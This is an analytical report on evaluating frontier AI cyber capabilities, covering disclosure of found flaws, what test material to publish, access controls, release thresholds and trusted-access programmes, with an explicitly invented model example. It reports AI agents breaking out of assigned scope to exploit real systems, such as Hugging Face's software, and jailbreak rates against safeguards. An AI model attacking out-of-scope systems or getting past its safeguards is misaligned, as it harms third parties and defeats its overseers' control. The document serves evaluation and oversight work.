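Even a test that stays in scope can find an unpatched flaw in a real product. The evaluator then has a duty of coordinated disclosure: telling the vendor privately and withholding the details until a fix is available. This duty usually comes from professional norms or a contract rather than computer-misuse law. Disclosure deadlines keep vendors from delaying indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, normally gives vendors 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon gives 45. Vendors can often get longer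 if they are close to a fix.

The evaluator should first confirm that a flaw found in testing is real, then send the vendor the affected version, a way to reproduce the problem and, if the model wrote one, a tested patch. Until the fix reaches users, the test logs are as dangerous as the exploit and need the same protection. If an agent used the flaw against a real organisation, the evaluator should tell that organisation immediately, regardless of the vendor's deadline for fixing it. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, so Hugging Face was both the victim and the vendor. Agents also exploited a flaw in software that OpenAI used internally, and OpenAI reported it to the supplier about 12 days later.

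A 90-day deadline that works for one flaw can fail for hundreds. At the pace of Project Glasswing between May and November, open-source maintainers would receive roughly 1,900 reports in 90 days and patch about 290, so most flaws would still be unpatched at the deadline. These totals combine many projects, and maintainers may fix the most dangerous flaws first.

Suppose a test finds 300 real flaws in one product, and the vendor can fix five a week. If the evaluator reports them all on the same day, the vendor will have fixed about 64 by the 90-day deadline, leaving 236 unfixed. Sending five reports a week would avoid this, but the vendor would not hear about the last flaws for more than a year, and attackers with a similar model could find them in the meantime.

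It would be better to give the vendor the whole list of flaws at once, ranked by how easily they can be exploited, with the earliest deadlines for the most dangerous. A company with its own engineers could then move more people to the work. Volunteers might prefer a short summary, with the full reports available when they are ready.

Evaluators can limit the work of disclosure by testing the model on planted flaws or old versions of software, which create few new disclosure duties. If the model searches a current product, each flaw it finds has to be disclosed. Before such a search, the evaluator should agree with the vendor on how many reports the vendor can handle and who will review them, and include that work in the test's budget.

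## What can be published without helping attackers?

A cyber test leaves the evaluator with six kinds of material: scores and times, descriptions of the tasks, the prompts and harness, transcripts of everything the model did, working exploits, and details of unpatched flaws. Defenders need some of this to know how fast they now have to patch, and outside experts need more than the score to check a result. But attackers also read whatever is public, so the evaluator has to decide who may see each kind.

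### What each kind of material gives away

Scores and times help attackers least. An attacker learns which model is worth paying for but still has to do the work. Defenders can learn that monthly updates are too slow if they read that a model turns published fixes into exploits in a median of 14 hours. Someone checking the result can compare the score with other tests if the evaluator also reports the number of attempts, the budget and the harness. A count alone is less useful. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions 181 usable attacks that Mythos Preview built from flaws in Firefox, but the number doesn't show how many different flaws the model used.

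Publishing a score for a single named product helps attackers. If an evaluator reports that a model broke into a certain router in four hours, attackers learn that a way in exists and roughly how long it takes to find. Evaluators should therefore report results for groups of products, each large enough that nobody can guess which product failed.

Describing an old, patched flaw gives attackers little and helps reviewers spot faulty tasks, but developers may train future models on the description. Even a sentence or two about an unpatched flaw is a serious hint. In CyberGym, giving GPT-4.1 short descriptions of the flaws more than doubled its success rate.

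Anyone who obtains a harness built for attack can connect it to another model. Defenders could also use it to scan their own code, and people checking the results need it to judge whether a weak harness lowered the model's score. A plain harness, such as a command line and a text editor, gives attackers almost no help, so evaluators can publish it and share the attack harness only with people they have vetted.

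Transcripts are the most useful material for someone checking a result because they show how the model got its score. A reader can't tell from ExploitGym's count of captured flags, for example, which ones an agent captured through the assigned flaw. But transcripts also contain the steps of successful attacks, and sometimes passwords. Removing these by hand is rarely practical. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, and if only a hundredth of that was new text, a reviewer would have to read about 550,000 words per run.

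A working exploit lets an attacker skip a phase that Google estimates takes more than a third of an attack's resources. The vendor needs the exploit to test the patch, but hardly anyone else does. Details of an unpatched flaw are almost as dangerous, because models can now build some exploits within hours.

The table lists three proposed levels of disclosure. Vetted reviewers are outside experts who have no stake in the result and have agreed to keep the material confidential.

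| Material | Public | Vetted reviewers | Evaluators only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and times | Results by group of products, with attempts, budgets and failures | Results for each task | Results that identify an unpatched product |
| Task descriptions | Retired tasks and a random sample of current ones | All tasks that use patched flaws | Tasks that use unpatched flaws |
| Prompts and harness | General instructions and a plain harness | The specialised harness | Passwords and keys for the test systems |
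| Transcripts | Short summaries, including of failed runs | A random sample, without passwords or unpatched flaws | Complete transcripts |
| Working exploits | How many the model built and what they achieved | A demonstration on the evaluators' machines | The exploits themselves |
| Unpatched flaws | The total | Totals by severity and type | Full details, which the vendor also receives |

Facts that are harmless separately may identify the target when combined, such as the type of product, the type of flaw and the date of the test. Someone should therefore check the whole public release for such combinations before it goes out.

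### RUSI's access–risk matrix

Developers face a related problem when they let outsiders test a model, because the outsiders could leak or misuse what they see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps these risks, drawing on three RUSI workshops and the views of 39 experts. It distinguishes three levels of access. At AL1, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. AL2 adds a partial view of the model's workings or the ability to train it further. AL3 gives full access, including the weights and training data.

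The matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means that the harm would be much harder to cause without that access, not that the harm is likely. Reconstruction means learning enough about how the model was trained to build a similar one, manipulation means altering the model itself, and weaponisation means using its abilities to cause real harm. Lingering access is access that continues after the evaluation should have ended.

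| Kind of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Jailbreak | Theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, lingering access | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading its internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponisation, stolen credentials | None |
| Changing its internals | Manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | None |
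| Settings | None | Jailbreak, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen credentials | Jailbreak |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, stolen credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and connections | Lingering access | Jailbreak | None |
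| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak |

In RUSI's matrix, evaluation data and results get one high rating, for accidental exposure, and a low one for weaponisation. The low rating is misleading for a cyber test because the matrix covers misuse of the model, and an attacker who steals an exploit the model has already written doesn't need the model. Evaluators should give exploits and unpatched flaws their own row, with a high rating for weaponisation.

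Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. They conclude that questions to the model and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, although access to settings has no high ratings in their matrix. They considered only closed models and private evaluators, and Google supported the project.

The recommended controls are sensible and mostly familiar from ordinary computer security. For example, developers should make credentials expire automatically, and evaluators should report dangerous abilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours. But files can still spread after they are shared only with vetted people. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model leaked on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Evaluators should therefore let reviewers examine sensitive material on a controlled machine instead of sending them copies.

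### Checking a result without the dangerous parts

Hiding a test's tasks from the developers whose models will take it can help keep the results reliable. In July 2026, NIST launched a testbed that does this, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) (NIST, 2026). Data providers contribute a dataset and a task that nobody else can see, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's name, task, score and margin of uncertainty. The secrecy is meant to prevent contamination, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

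NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* can't yet support an admissibility test, because its first three tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A cyber version would also need closed networks in which agents can work for hours. But in AITE a neutral host holds the tasks, so the developer can't tune its model to them, and that arrangement is worth copying.

Outsiders also need some assurance that the hidden tasks are sound. Evaluators could finalise the full set before the test and let an outside reviewer pick some at random for publication afterwards. If six of 60 tasks were faulty, a random sample of 12 would include at least one faulty task about 75% of the time. The evaluators would have to replace the 12 published tasks, but vetted reviewers could inspect the rest privately, so those could be used again.

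Evaluators can publish results on flaws that are still dangerous by masking identifying details. Heldt and colleagues, for example, gave scores for environments labelled only with letters and numbers.

Another check is to have someone else examine or repeat the runs. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, then gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. This kind of review can catch scoring mistakes but not runs that a company has left out, so an independent rerun is stronger evidence. For a rerun, getting access to the cyber range and to a model with its safeguards off is harder than paying for the runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 12 runs of Zero Energy would come to about $2,000.

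Evaluators can also publish more once the flaws are fixed. How long they wait should depend on when owners install the fix, not on when a patch is first released. For the Linux flaws on Pixel phones, that would typically have meant waiting at least six months longer.

### Proving that a finding existed

An evaluator can use a cryptographic commitment to keep a finding secret now and prove later that it had the finding by a certain date. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code called a hash. Changing one character of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another document with the same hash. The evaluator publishes the hash first and the document after the flaw is fixed. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and check that it matches the published one.

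Anthropic publishes hashes of documents describing flaws found by Mythos Preview and its other models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each document includes the flaw's location, its description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. Anthropic's public ledger shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic sends the report to the maintainers, then adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw, and publishes the document so that readers can check it against the hash. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2.

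The ledger makes some kinds of cheating difficult. Anthropic can't quietly turn a vague suspicion into a precise finding, because the new document wouldn't match the old hash. Anthropic also keeps the hashes of withdrawn findings, so readers can see how many it has dropped. In November it lowered three of its totals, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, mainly because it had counted many flaws more than once.

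The dates are less reliable. Anthropic warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it calculated or listed the hash. The ledger therefore proves only that a finding existed by the time someone outside the company saw its hash. Anthropic could fix this by having an independent service timestamp its new hashes every day.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, that the model found it unaided, or how long the search took. To support a claim about speed, evaluators would need to publish a hash of the complete logs and let reviewers examine the logs themselves. They should also add a long random string to anything short before hashing it. If they hashed only a whole-number percentage, anyone could calculate the hashes of all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

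### A warning without details

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned of weaknesses in cryptography after American AI companies disclosed discoveries that affected some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat, but they urged industry to upgrade faster because they expected criminals and hostile states to get similar models. The Paypers reports that the agencies did not identify the affected systems or give a timetable or technical requirements.

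*Feds*, a report in The Record (Matishak and Martin, 2026), describes a separate, more urgent notice from the NSA. The agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. It also told them to remove several cryptographic methods that the government does not approve, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not claim that anyone had broken those methods.

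Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a way in which quantum computers might attack some post-quantum cryptography. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that an outside group of cryptographers considered such threats largely hypothetical. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery but would not name the companies behind it. In the same article, Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, said such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual", and Joseph Hall, of the company Quantum Secure Encryption, thought the government was describing rapid mathematical progress, not announcing that a system had been broken.

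Other people guessed at what the agencies had left unsaid. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes far beyond what the agencies said, although the article acknowledges that no company has publicly announced such a breakthrough.

The warning was still useful, because operators can move to the new standards without knowing which old method is weak. But they can't tell which of their systems to upgrade first, and attackers now know there is a weakness to look for. The same approach would work badly for an ordinary software flaw, since defenders have to know which product to patch.

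In July, Anthropic could be much more open about new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. It said neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk. For the December discoveries, the agencies could reasonably withhold the method. Publishing a hash of the findings and naming independent cryptographers who had checked them would have made the warning easier to trust without revealing the method.

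### Does secrecy hide weak tests?

Withholding details of a test can keep dangerous information from attackers, but it can also hide the test's flaws. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, Tom's Hardware accepted that the company had security reasons for withholding details but complained that this made the findings hard to assess. Anthropic's claim of thousands of serious flaws relied on 198 reports that contractors reviewed by hand. In June, flyingpenguin (2026) objected that the 90.6% accuracy rate covered only 1,752 of 23,019 findings.

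Anthropic could have answered much of this criticism without revealing any flaws. It prioritises critical and high-severity findings for review, so the reviewed ones may not be typical. If reviewers had checked 400 findings chosen at random and confirmed 90% of them, Anthropic would have known the confirmation rate for the whole collection to within about three percentage points.

The US government has also withheld results. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. Senator Ted Budd raised the matter in a letter released on June 30 (Senator Budd's office, 2026), and in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the decision. Khanna's letter quotes a preliminary finding by CAISI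 and AISI that the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Potential users can take warning from that finding and attackers learn no technique from it, so security is a poor reason to withhold results like it. The NSA's benchmark is classified, which makes it even harder for outsiders to judge.

Testers have two strong reasons to hide tasks. Leaked answers can raise a model's score, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, and a public collection of tasks with working solutions would give attackers ready-made exploits. These reasons justify hiding unpatched flaws, exploits and tasks still in use, but not the number of attempts, the budget, the share of faulty tasks or who paid for the test.

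### A summary that would be safe to publish

The one-page summary below is for an invented model, Corvane 3, and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The final version before release, with safeguards off and as sold |
| Comparison | Specialists without AI, and with the best model already on sale |
| Evaluator | An independent laboratory, which the developer paid a fixed fee in advance |
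| Tasks | 60 patched flaws to find, exploit and repair; 200 others for judging exploitability; five invented organisations for ranking patches |
| Limits | Seven days and $2,000 in tokens per task |
| Success | An exploit must reach a stated goal with normal defences on; a patch must keep the program working and resist new attacks by a separate team |
| Departures from scope | Two in 360 runs, both inside the closed network and both counted as unsolved |
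| Outside checks | Two reviewers read 36 transcripts chosen at random and reran 12 tasks |
| Commitments | The evaluator published hashes of all 60 flaw tasks before the test and released 12, chosen at random by the reviewers, afterwards |
| Withheld | The other 48 flaw tasks, all exploits, and details of three unpatched flaws that the evaluator has reported to vendors |
| Not measured | Performance against an active security team, and the time owners take to install patches |

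| Result | No AI | Best model on sale | Corvane 3, safeguards off | Corvane 3, as sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found within a day, of 60 | 9 | 24 | 33 | 31 |
| Exploitability verdicts, precision and recall | 80%, 60% | 85%, 73% | 88%, 80% | 88%, 79% |
| Expected loss above the best patching order | 20% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Exploits built within a day, of 60 | 6 | 18 | 30 | 7 |
| Exploits built within seven days, of 60 | 21 | 33 | 42 | 22 |
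| Median time to exploit | Over 7 days | 5.5 days | 1 day | Over 7 days |
| Sound patches within a day, of 60 | 12 | 24 | 27 | 26 |
| Sound patches within seven days, of 60 | 39 | 45 | 48 | 48 |
| Median time to sound patch | 4.5 days | 2 days | 1.5 days | 1.5 days |

With its safeguards off, Corvane 3 makes exploit building 5.5 times as fast as it is with the best model on sale, but patching only 1.3 times as fast. As sold, it helps specialists patch but hardly helps them build exploits, even though the evaluator let them try to bypass the safeguards. An attacker who reads the summary learns that the unprotected model would be worth stealing, but not how to steal it or attack any product.

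A critic can also test the claims, because the summary gives counts as well as medians. The specialists built 12 more exploits within a day using the unprotected Corvane 3 than using the best model on sale. By a rough calculation, the true difference is between 3 and 37 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. After seven days the difference is nine exploits, which could be due to chance.

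## What should a test result change about a release?

A developer with Corvane 3's results still has to decide who gets the model. It should write the rule for that decision before the test, because a company that has seen the scores can usually find a reason to release. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published such rules in a frontier AI framework, which sets thresholds, or levels of ability at which the company promises to add safeguards or hold a model back.

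### What the thresholds measure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists six companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The table shortens them and leaves out Microsoft's lower levels and a Meta threshold for fraud.

| Company | The model crosses the threshold if it | Mentions time or defenders? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate exploits, beyond what public research and tools allow | No |
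| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | No |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Breaks into a well-protected company network automatically | No |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Finds and exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them | Defenders |
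| Microsoft, Critical | Helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or helps experts attack hardened targets in new ways | No |
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Builds zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | No |

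None of these thresholds gives a number of hours or days, and only Amazon's names a baseline. The AI company Magic has a more precise threshold, a tenfold cut in what an expert spends to find zero-days. Meta's Cyber 2 comes closest to comparing the two loops, since it depends on whether attackers or defenders get to a flaw first. But it counts a flaw as dealt with once a patch exists, even though many owners won't have installed it, and it doesn't specify whether the defenders have the same model.

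In its discussion of the thresholds, the Forum adds that cutting the time an attack takes is a form of uplift, and that companies have to weigh the benefits to defenders. It also admits that companies must judge how much uplift is too much, because the thresholds use words such as "significant" and "meaningful". Most thresholds concern people with little skill, and the frameworks generally don't discuss what a model adds to the most skilled, best-funded groups. A test that times specialists would help fill that gap.

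OpenAI calls its rules the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objects that the High level requires a model to automate attacks, although models might greatly help human attackers before they can automate anything. This is a serious gap, because a model that halved the time a specialist needs to build an exploit could fall below the High level. OpenAI later described High as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions, which would cover such a model. Anthropic's threshold already covers it, because that threshold includes models that enhance attacks without automating them.

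### How OpenAI applied its Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

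OpenAI released Astra despite the rating, but first it delayed parts of the model's development, trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and added monitors that stop an agent when its actions look unauthorised. It also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, then judged that the remaining risk was low enough for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the delay to the test result and also to the break-in at Hugging Face, which exposed weaknesses in the company's own controls.

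*Path to Astra* reports which exploits the model built and that it used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives no times and no patching results, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra speeds up attack or defence more. The safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected them to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and that they may stop long-running tasks unrelated to security. A patching test on the version without safeguards would not show these interruptions.

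### Between release and refusal

A developer with a worrying result has four main options short of abandoning the model. Stronger safeguards slow down attackers who use the product, but also some defenders. Trusted access gives vetted defenders abilities that the public product lacks. Early access for defenders is trusted access with an end date. Executive Order 14409 encourages this arrangement through its "trusted partners", and it performed best in most of Landolt and colleagues' simulations. Delay withholds the model from everyone, so it makes sense mainly when the developer needs time for something specific, such as repairing a safeguard or letting vendors patch flaws that the test uncovered.

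How useful a head start can be depends on how quickly defenders install updates and how soon rivals catch up. Linux fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones. The freely available GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 on one of AISI's cyber ranges less than seven months after Opus 4.5 came out. A six-month head start could therefore protect many phone owners before attackers had an equally good model. It would do much less for hospitals, which take 491 days on average to patch and would benefit more from help with installing updates.

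### Who gets trusted access

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary use. The table gives the rules that OpenAI had published by late November 2026.

| Access | Who can have it | Models with fewer refusals | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | None | Reviewing and patching code |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Ranking flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking patches |
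| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with a few exceptions | Those in Blue, several newer models including Astra, and specialised cyber models | Penetration testing and building exploits |

Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended work and how much the applicant could improve security for others. Approved applicants may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

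Anthropic started with organisations, through Project Glasswing, and has since opened its Cyber Verification Program to vetted professionals.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that vetting can fail when people fake credentials, change employers or misuse access from inside a legitimate organisation. It also notes that manual checks are hard to scale.

### Do the programmes speed up defence?

The best figures on Daybreak measure refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models answered requests for advanced work, such as developing an exploit chain.

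| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference to how often a model answered these requests. OpenAI intends Blue for ordinary defensive work, which this evaluation didn't cover, so it may still be useful there. But a defender who needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous would need access to Red. The percentages measure only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right or saved time.

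OpenAI cites a customer's testimony as evidence of time saved. Jared Atkinson, technology chief of the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that older models had failed to complete over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. That could be a very large saving, but OpenAI chose the statement for a product announcement, and Atkinson was describing vulnerability research, not patching.

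On November 5, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Red customers and rated it Critical. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, Mehraj reported for Reuters that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious Firefox flaws and develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. They had sent maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches. Mehraj also reported that Mozilla had only begun to release its fixes. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) therefore seems premature in repeating a claim that the software's owners had already patched everything.

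The Vanguard USA puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. These results show what a well-funded team at the model's developer can do, which may be far more than a typical customer achieves.

OpenAI had a good opportunity to measure the benefit to customers, because it planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to the remaining Red customers over several weeks. If it had chosen at random who got the model first, it could have compared how quickly the early and late groups patched their systems. Developers could do this whenever they widen access in stages, with almost no extra effort.

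### A decision table

The rule below sets a default decision based on the measured speed-ups. Here, a model "speeds up" a loop if people are at least 1.5 times as fast with the model as with the best one that attackers can already get. The 1.5 threshold is a judgement, and a developer could defend a different one chosen before the test.

| The model speeds up | Default decision | What could change the decision |
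|---|---|---|
| Attack only | Give it to vendors and a few vetted testers, and withhold it from general sale | Safeguards that remove the attacker's gain in the finished product |
| Defence only | Release it generally, with extra help for slow patchers | Evidence of faster attacks in a stage the test left out |
| Both | Give it to defenders first for a fixed period, then release it with safeguards | A longer or shorter exposure window when both sides have it |
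| Neither | Release it generally with the usual safeguards | A much lower cost per attack, even at the same speed |

If the uncertainty range includes 1.5, the result doesn't show whether the model speeds up that loop. The cautious rule is to treat an unclear attack result as a speed-up and an unclear defence result as no speed-up. Defenders lose out if that assumption is wrong, so an unclear result should lead to more testing before a long restriction.

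For all four rows, the model must separately be shown to stay reliably within its assigned scope. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in AISI's simulation, which used a different task, Astra attacked out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. Staying in scope in one setting therefore isn't enough to justify letting an agent work unsupervised.

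### Corvane 3 with three baselines

Suppose the test of 60 flaws measures each of Corvane 3's speed-ups to within a factor of 1.6 either way, at 95% confidence. Specialists using the protected version need over seven days to build an exploit, compared with 5.5 days using the best model already on sale, so it doesn't speed up attack. It makes patching 1.3 times as fast, but the range is 0.8 to 2.1, so it's unclear whether defenders gain. Under the cautious rule, this result falls in the "neither" row, and the developer can sell the protected version generally.

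The decision about the version with its safeguards off depends on the baseline. In the last row of the table, a rival has since published the weights of a model that lets specialists build an exploit in 1.1 days and a sound patch in 1.6 days.

| Baseline | Exploit building | Patching | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Over 7 times as fast (at least 4.4) | 3.0 times (1.9–4.8) | Defenders first, then release with safeguards |
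| Best model on sale | 5.5 times (3.4–8.8) | 1.3 times (0.8–2.1) | Vendors and vetted testers only |
| New open-weight rival | 1.1 times (0.7–1.8) | 1.1 times (0.7–1.7) | Test more, then probably release |

Corvane 3 helps both attackers and defenders a great deal compared with working without AI. But defenders already get most of their gain from existing models, which cut patching time from 4.5 days to 2, and Corvane 3 saves them only another half day. Attackers would get most of their gain from Corvane 3 itself. The right comparison for this decision is therefore with the best model on sale, and it changes the verdict from eventual general release to restriction.

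The rival's release reverses it again, though not immediately. The upper end of the range for exploit building is 1.8, so 60 flaws are too few to rule out a speed-up of 1.5. If the estimate stayed at 1.1, the evaluators would need about 140 flaws to bring the upper end below 1.5.

A developer should use a rival's model as the baseline only if attackers can get access to it. A model restricted to vetted users doesn't qualify, because otherwise two companies could each justify a general release by pointing to the other's restricted model. The comparison with no AI is still worth keeping, as a way to limit the total speed-up from a series of releases.

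### Is restricted access worth it?

One objection is that rivals catch up too quickly for restrictions to matter. Schneier points out that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published Mythos results with smaller, cheaper models. OpenAI says in its cybersecurity action plan that frontier cyber ability is unlikely to stay in a few hands.

Reproducing a published finding can be much easier than making it, so Aisle's result is weaker evidence than a fresh search would be. Still, the objection is correct that restrictions are temporary. Schneier himself expects AI to favour defenders in the long run and the danger to be greatest in the short term, so even a few months of restriction are valuable if defenders use them. Defenders have used this time unevenly. Mozilla quickly fixed its Firefox flaws, while many open-source maintainers fell far behind on Anthropic's reports.

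Safeguards also do little against skilled attackers. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) calls them "modestly effective" for models that run on the developer's own machines, and notes that skilled users can switch to open models, which they can run without restrictions. He puts the best Chinese models six months to a year behind the frontier in general ability, though some recent ones match frontier models more closely on certain tasks.

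OpenAI's figures support his caution. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and classifiers and account monitoring give OpenAI further chances to stop an attacker. Safeguards can therefore slow attackers and increase their risk, but a developer shouldn't rely on them to keep a dangerous ability from a determined expert.

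A third complaint is that restricted access favours large firms. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that small organisations may lack the staff to pass strict vetting, and so could lose useful tools. Daybreak's rules support the complaint, because in late November reduced refusals on Astra were still available only in Red, which individuals can't normally join. OpenAI had said on September 1 that advanced cyber access to Astra would later expand through Blue. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed.

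To help small defenders, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to ask for subsidised access. Small organisations also benefit when a large vendor fixes software they use. But subsidies don't make the vetting easier to pass, and a vendor's patch doesn't fix a clinic's badly configured server. OpenAI could do more for small defenders by letting the maintainer of a widely used program qualify for Red based on that work, with stricter monitoring in place of a company's security department.

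### When the result expires

A result holds only for the conditions of the test. A better harness or a larger budget can make the same model faster, so the developer should repeat the test when customers or attackers get either one. These changes can also affect how models compare. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber when each could take 300 turns, but OpenAI found that the gap narrowed at 600.

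A model also needs a new test after further training. GPT-5.6-Cyber is GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training on cyber tasks, and OpenAI evaluated it separately before release. It improved on some of those tasks but stayed at the High level. Other extra training might have pushed it above that level, and OpenAI could not have learned this from the original model's score.

A rival's release takes less work to handle because it changes the baseline, not the developer's own model. Evaluators can test the rival on the stored tasks and recalculate the speed-ups, provided the tasks have stayed private. For Corvane 3, that was enough to reopen the decision. The developer should also set an expiry date, perhaps four months after the test, since attackers may improve their tools without anyone noticing.

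A retest is useful only if the developer can act on the result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own machines if people clearly misuse it. A developer that publishes the weights can't take them back, so it should require stronger evidence before publishing them than before selling access.
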